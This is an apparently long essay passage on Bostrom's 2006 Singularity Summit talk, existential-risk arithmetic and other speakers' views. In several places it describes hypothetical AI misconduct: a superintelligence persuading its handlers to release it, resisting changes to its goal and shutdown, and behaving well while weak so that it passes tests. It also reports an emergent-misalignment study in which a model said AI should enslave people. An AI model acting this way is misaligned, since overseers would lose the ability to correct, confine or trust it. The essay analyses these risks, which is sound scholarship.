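If this century's risk is r = 20% and we cut it by f = 10%, it falls from 20% to 18%, which gains a tenth of the value of one century. Eliminating the risk would gain the value of one century. That is a great deal of good, but far less than the value of 10 million years. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would gain only a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might well be better.

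The result changes if the risk later falls. The table shows what the same cut, from 20% to 18% this century, would gain under different assumptions. The last two rows apply Thorstad's reasoning to a danger that ends with this century.

| Risk in later centuries | Gain, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% for ever | 0.1 |
| Falls to 0.1% after ten centuries | 2.8 |
| Falls to 0.1% after two centuries | 16 |
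| Falls to 0.1% after this century | 20 |
| Vanishes after this century, and humanity lasts a billion years | 200,000 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for the two-century case, but his own formula and table give 16.)

So Bostrom needs a further premise, that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He did not state it in the talk, and his reason for fearing human activity counts against it, because if new technologies make this century dangerous, newer ones may make later centuries dangerous too. His first and fourth premises are also in tension. If the risk never falls, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point does a hundred times as much good when the risk is 0.2% per century as when it is 20%, because humanity can then expect a longer future.

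Thorstad considers several reasons why the danger might pass. Humanity might become wiser, or richer societies might spend more on safety. He finds neither strong enough to produce the enormous drop in risk that the argument requires. He leaves aside a third possibility, which he attributes to Bostrom's later work, that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage all the risks. The dispute may well depend on that possibility.

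*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on an effective altruism forum, argues that Thorstad needs to be almost certain that the risk will never fall close to zero. Even a 1% chance of the table's last row would be worth 2,000 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. These replies can save the fourth premise, but they make it depend on an outcome that may be improbable, and they give no reason to accept it to people who distrust arguments of that kind.

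### The interests of people alive today

Many people do not think that failing to create a happy person is a loss to anyone. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. By that measure, extinction would be a terrible disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important without overriding everything else.

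Bostrom added that if some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from radical life extension, they would have an interest in speed as well as safety, because they could die of old age while waiting for it.

His 2026 paper applies this thought to superintelligence. In its simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If building it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

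Bostrom then considers delaying superintelligence while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years. He also models a preference for earlier benefits and the possibility that extra centuries matter less to people than the decades they already expect. In most of these models, the best delay is still short. He recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment.

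In 2003 Bostrom would have accepted a delay of 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. His newer paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, differs mostly in whose interests he counts. He has not withdrawn the earlier argument, and he says the new one does not by itself support any policy. In a note posted with the paper, he says he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but left that for future work "which might never get done". The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom, who had praised Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a possible alarm bell for the world, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

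### What Bostrom proposed

At Stanford, Bostrom's practical suggestions were mostly about learning more. He wanted research on how to study existential risks and on particular categories such as nanotechnology and AI, as well as institutions and communities of scholars and policymakers concerned with the subject. He also listed specific projects: networks to detect pandemics, surveys of asteroids and other near-Earth objects, work on nanotechnology safety, and research on Friendly AI.

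The asteroid surveys are an odd choice for Bostrom, who thought natural hazards were a minor part of the problem and had called the asteroid risk "knowably small" a few minutes earlier. He probably chose them because they cost little. In 2002 he had noted that some of the lesser risks were fairly cheap to counter.

Bostrom's proposals in the 2002 paper had been much bolder, and none of them were on the 2006 list. He had called for governments to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and for a public watchdog over hazardous physics experiments. He had also argued that, as a last resort, a group of countries might have to use force against one that refused to regulate a technology capable of destroying the world.

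Bostrom said only that his proposals came to mind, not that they were the best available. He told the audience that "we don't really know" what people should do, and that an idea which seems likely to reduce existential risk will sometimes increase it. Thorstad gives an example from Ord, in which a technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

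## Superintelligence in Bostrom's account and in the other speakers'

Bostrom's talk had artificial intelligence in its title, but fewer than ten sentences of the transcript on IEET's website are about it. He listed "badly programmed superintelligence" second among the bangs, the sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life. He said such a disaster was easier to picture if the takeoff was very rapid, but that it could also happen in a softer one. He thought superintelligence and nanotechnological weapons would rank high among the things that might ever destroy humanity. His shrieks, in which only a narrow part of a good future comes about, included an upload that takes over the world and "some sort of flawed superintelligence", whose flaw he didn't describe. He returned to AI only at the end, when he suggested research on its risks and on Friendly AI.

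In the talk, Bostrom did not explain how programmers might get a superintelligence wrong or why they couldn't just correct it afterwards, and he left the organisers' question unanswered. He had dealt with all of this three years earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003), where he wrote that a superintelligence could "help us reduce or eliminate other existential risks", and gave the example of advanced nanotechnology in warfare or terrorism. The organisers' question, in the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded, is so close to the paper's wording that whoever wrote it probably took it from there.

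### Bostrom's other work on superintelligence

In 1998 Bostrom joined an online discussion of Vinge's prediction that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. He complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three things: extremely fast technological progress, the creation of superintelligence, and a future that nobody can predict. Any of these could happen without the others, so Vinge's singularity, which combined them, was only one possible scenario. If nanotechnology came without superintelligence, for example, progress would be very fast by today's standards, but people would still need years to design complicated machines.

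Bostrom especially disliked including unpredictability in the definition of the singularity. If people could know nothing about the world afterwards, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not foresee the effects of their actions. He thought people could predict quite a lot. A superintelligence would reshape the world according to its values, and its creators could influence those values. The "event horizon" definition in the Summit's programme eight years later was weaker, but it still emphasised unpredictability, an emphasis Bostrom thought harmful.

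His 1998 comment also contains an early version of his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it was hard to see why anyone would choose to build it. Bostrom's 2003 paper replaces the benches with paperclips and explains how such a machine could be built by accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

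One reason the programmers could not correct the mistake is the superintelligence's power. Bostrom thought reaching human-level AI would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last step might take days rather than years. The first superintelligence might then have no rival. Confining it to a computer with only a text link to the outside might not work, because it could persuade its handlers to let it out.

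The second reason is that a superintelligence would not want to change its goal. Suppose its top goal is X, and it considers changing that goal to Y. It judges this option, like every other, by how well it serves X. A machine that wanted Y would do less for X, so it rejects the change. Bostrom offered this as reassurance, since a friendly superintelligence will stay friendly, but a paperclip maker would defend its goal for the same reason.

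Bostrom noted that the argument may not apply to people, who have many competing drives and perhaps no top goal. It applies to a machine with one clearly defined top goal, and he recommended building superintelligence that way so that it would stay friendly. This recommendation is risky because the design would protect a mistaken goal just as well as a good one. A machine with muddled motives would be less dependable, but its makers might have a better chance of improving it.

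Greater intelligence alone would not solve the problem. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be better than people at ethics, to the extent that reasoning can answer ethical questions. People could ask it what they would want if they had much longer to think, or what they meant by a badly worded request. But it would also have to care about the answer, because a superintelligence built to make paperclips could understand that nobody wanted so many and still keep making them.

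The 2003 paper also describes less obvious failures. The creators might design a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or it might produce a "false utopia", which looks desirable now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. These failures are probably closer than the paperclip maker to what Bostrom meant at Stanford by a flawed superintelligence, because the paperclip maker leaves nobody alive and would therefore be a bang.

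In the same paper he argued that superintelligence was also a remedy. He thought people would probably build it eventually if it was possible, so they would have to face its risks. Whether they also had to face the risks of nanotechnology depended on which came first. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 10% + 90% × 20% = 28%. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

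This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If waiting gave researchers time to reduce its risk from 20% to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%, slightly better than rushing. Care and speed can therefore conflict, and Bostrom did not say in 2003 how to choose between them. Still, he had a clear answer to the organisers' question. Leaving it out meant that the audience heard about superintelligence only as a danger, not as a protection, which made his talk gloomier about AI than his published views.

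In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the reasoning behind the paperclip example into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. A paperclip maker and a machine built to cure cancer would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. The 2003 paper already contained essentially the orthogonality thesis, though not under that name. Instrumental convergence was mostly new, and it explains why even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous.

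Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed these arguments at length and centred on the "control problem" of how to make sure that a superintelligence does what people intend. He warned that an AI with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, so passing tests would prove little. In an interview with The Register (2015), he compared humanity to an infant or teenager with increasingly powerful instruments. He wanted people to work hard on the control problem before they built superintelligence. His 2026 paper on timing gives more weight to speed.

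The phrase "badly programmed" now sounds dated, because nobody writes a top goal into a large language model. Developers train it on huge amounts of text and then reinforce the behaviour they want, and they cannot read its aims in its code. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a version of GPT-4o on examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and asserted that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This supports Bostrom's fear that developers can create motives they never intended, but it fits his picture of a single, fixed top goal much less well, since the model misbehaved only some of the time.

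### Whether superintelligence would be good news

Kurzweil was the most hopeful of the speakers at Stanford. CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* quotes his prediction that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Ageing and illness would be reversible, pollution would stop, and hunger and poverty would end. Bostrom's 2003 list of what a superintelligence could do is almost the same, and includes an indefinite lifespan and the end of disease, poverty and environmental destruction. Bostrom agreed with Kurzweil about what was possible but counted on it less.

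In *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril of Accelerating Change* (2006), published three months after the Summit, even Kurzweil accepted that technology brings serious perils. Yudkowsky thought everything depended on getting the design right. In the newspaper preview that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he said the outcome could be "very, very good" or "very, very bad". His view is very close to Bostrom's position in 2003.

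More and Doctorow also seem to have had doubts, though their titles and announced questions are a poor guide to their conclusions. More's full title, on MIRI's list of recordings, ends with the question of whether superintelligence will come with "superwisdom". Judging by his views in 2003, Bostrom would have answered that it could easily have the wisdom and still lack the motivation to act on it. In the 1998 discussion, More had doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent. A mind that thought like a person but much faster would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. If he was right, people would have more than a few days to notice a mistake.

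Doctorow's title offered a choice between a singularity and a dark age, and the organisers asked him whether technology would "serve us, or control us". A year later, on Boing Boing, he introduced the singularity by the novelist Ken MacLeod's name for it, "The Rapture of the Nerds", a comparison with the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven.

Hofstadter disliked the prospect of superintelligence. In a later interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that a world with AI would be "too alien for me" and that Kurzweil's future "certainly would spell the end of human life". Bostrom's definition of existential risk allows for human beings to develop into something else without catastrophe, but Hofstadter evidently thought something would be lost even if the successors flourished.

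McKibben also objected to the prospect of success. According to a blogger's live notes in Fight Aging!'s roundup, he told the audience that people should aim to live rather than to live forever, and that they were less happy than fifty years earlier. The blogger countered that people can do both, and that a decline in happiness doesn't show that technology caused it. McKibben made a more substantial argument in his book *Enough*, which Fight Aging!'s *Healthy Life Extension Versus Living Forever* (2004) summarises. Without death, he argued, people could no longer sacrifice themselves for their children, and would have no deadline to make them devote their lives to their work.

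Bostrom and McKibben could therefore disagree about whether the same future was a disaster. If everyone became healthy and immortal, Bostrom might see humanity fulfilling its potential, while McKibben would see people losing much of what gives life meaning. If humanity permanently gave up the technologies McKibben feared, Bostrom would probably call that a crunch.

### How anyone could know

Kurzweil relied on trends. Dick Lepre, who attended the Summit and wrote about it on Daily Kos, recalled Kurzweil's example of the human genome project, which scientists had planned to finish in 15 years. After half that time they had finished only 1%, but they completed the rest in the next five years. Lepre warned that his numbers might be slightly off, but a share that doubles every year does grow from 1% to 100% in just under seven years.

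The example shows that people can badly underestimate exponential growth, but not that AI is growing towards human intelligence in the same way. The genome has a known length, so scientists could measure what fraction they had read. Nobody in 2006 knew what fraction of the work towards a thinking machine was complete, or whether faster computers would be enough to finish it.

Hofstadter pressed this kind of doubt. An attendee's post, steve.blog's *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), describes him using his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds. In *Science and Reason*'s assessment, his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blogger's summary of Hofstadter's Stanford talk, describes him as sceptical about short timescales and immortality but worried that mainstream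 scientists were not taking the central ideas seriously or looking for good arguments against them.

Yudkowsky based his argument on how intelligence works rather than on Kurzweil's curves. Documenting the Coming Singularity's *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007) summarises his talk. On a scale of intelligence that includes mice and lizards, all people are close together, though people usually think of a scale that runs only from the least to the most able human. The small step up to human intelligence transformed the world. Yudkowsky took the term "intelligence explosion" from the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use its new ability to do so again. The argument gives no date, and it depends on each improvement making the next one easy enough to keep the process going. More's doubts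 about speed apply here too.

Bostrom's argument required less knowledge of the future than the other speakers' arguments did. In 2003 he wrote only that there was no good reason to assign a negligible probability to superintelligence arriving within the lifetime of some people then alive. As with existential risk in general, he thought a small probability was enough to justify concern. Kurzweil's forecasts could be off by fifty years without affecting this argument. But it offers little help in deciding which dangers to work on first.

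### What people should do

Three days before the Summit, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that no speaker was likely to call for government regulation of AI. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) wanted rules backed by a broad public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, and treaties on intelligent weapons. After reading the speakers' statements on the Summit website, he thought Bostrom was the most likely to call for regulation, because Bostrom had written about regulating nanotechnology and biotechnology and was clear about the dangers of AI. Bostrom did not, and he proposed no rules for the people building AI.

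Hibbard also reported that Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that anything similar would work for AI, because a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one's precautions. Kurzweil still expected AI to share human values, because it would be part of our bodies and brains and so "it will be us". Hibbard replied that some people's values have caused great misery for others, and that most people might reject a society in which a few were vastly more intelligent than the rest. Bostrom made a similar point at Stanford when he objected to one person's upload taking over the world.

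By Hibbard's account, Yudkowsky was contemptuous of regulation, and his institute seemed to hope to build a friendly AI that would take over before governments could react. Hibbard thought this very unlikely to work. McKibben wanted to prohibit the radical new technologies, which Hibbard considered both politically impossible and a shameful waste of their benefits. Kurzweil also opposed giving up the technologies. Bostrom's list of research projects was the least controversial proposal, partly because it avoided the question of who should be allowed to build a superintelligence.

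Hibbard would have chosen James Hughes, who co-founded IEET with Bostrom, to speak, and Hughes did speak at the next Summit. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) considered machine minds of greater than human ability very likely within fifty years and called for steps to keep them from threatening everyone else.

### The audience's reaction

Pessimism at the summit extended beyond Bostrom. On Daily Kos, Lepre wrote that he was "stunned by the reactionary attitude" of many speakers and much of the audience, and that many speakers feared Kurzweil's ideas would lead to disaster. Another account in Fight Aging!'s roundup reports that the loudest applause went to the most "reactionary views". The two accounts agree about the mood, though both writers were enthusiasts for new technology and may have been quick to see hostility.

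Lepre thought the technology was worth trying as long as the risk of disaster was "minuscule". Bostrom could have accepted that condition, but he saw no good reason to believe the risk was that small.

Bostrom differed from the other speakers in his method, since he defined existential risk, sorted disasters into classes and argued from expected value. LaBlogga (2006), in *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, complained that people in the field worked mostly alone and did not share "a common nomenclature", which Bostrom was offering. His classification also included dangers on both sides of the day's main argument, because a civilisation could lose its future by stopping technology altogether or by using it to create the wrong kind of posthuman world.

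Bostrom's talk seems to have made little impression at the time. CNNMoney's article is about Kurzweil and Thrun and does not mention him. Lepre singled out Kurzweil, Thrun, Drexler and John Smart. Science and Reason's author found the talks by Kurzweil, Hofstadter and Thrun valuable, and remarked that whether the singularity would be good or bad was a matter for "mere philosophers and op ed writers". Neither attendee discussed Bostrom's talk, nor did steve.blog. Bostrom, with a risk diagram, was competing for attention with Thrun's films of a car that had driven itself across a desert.

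### Similar talks at later Summits

Other speakers later returned to Bostrom's subjects. At the 2009 Summit in New York, Yudkowsky spoke on "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks". A live report in The New Atlantis (2009) describes him listing several biases, including scope neglect, which Bostrom had illustrated with the birds. He also said that people can't remember an extinction and find it hard to imagine future technology. He ended by asking why a country spends millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. The reporter objected that people disagree about which threats are existential, that science alone cannot settle the matter because it involves values, and that a society that spent everything on survival would forget what it was living for.

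Yudkowsky may not have got any of this from Bostrom's talk, since the two had been exchanging ideas for years. By August 2006 Yudkowsky had drafted a chapter on the same theme, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), for a book that Bostrom was co-editing. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Yudkowsky on friendliness and on the difficulty of confining an AI.

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, covered much of what Bostrom's talk had lacked in her 2009 talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. She explained why a superintelligence need not hate people to kill them. Whatever its goal, it could probably serve that goal better by rearranging the matter and energy around it, and "most ways of rearranging humans would kill us". She thought a controlled intelligence explosion could also save humanity, if its designers chose the right goal before it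 began. Bostrom had given a similar answer in 2003 to the question the organisers later set him for the 2006 summit.
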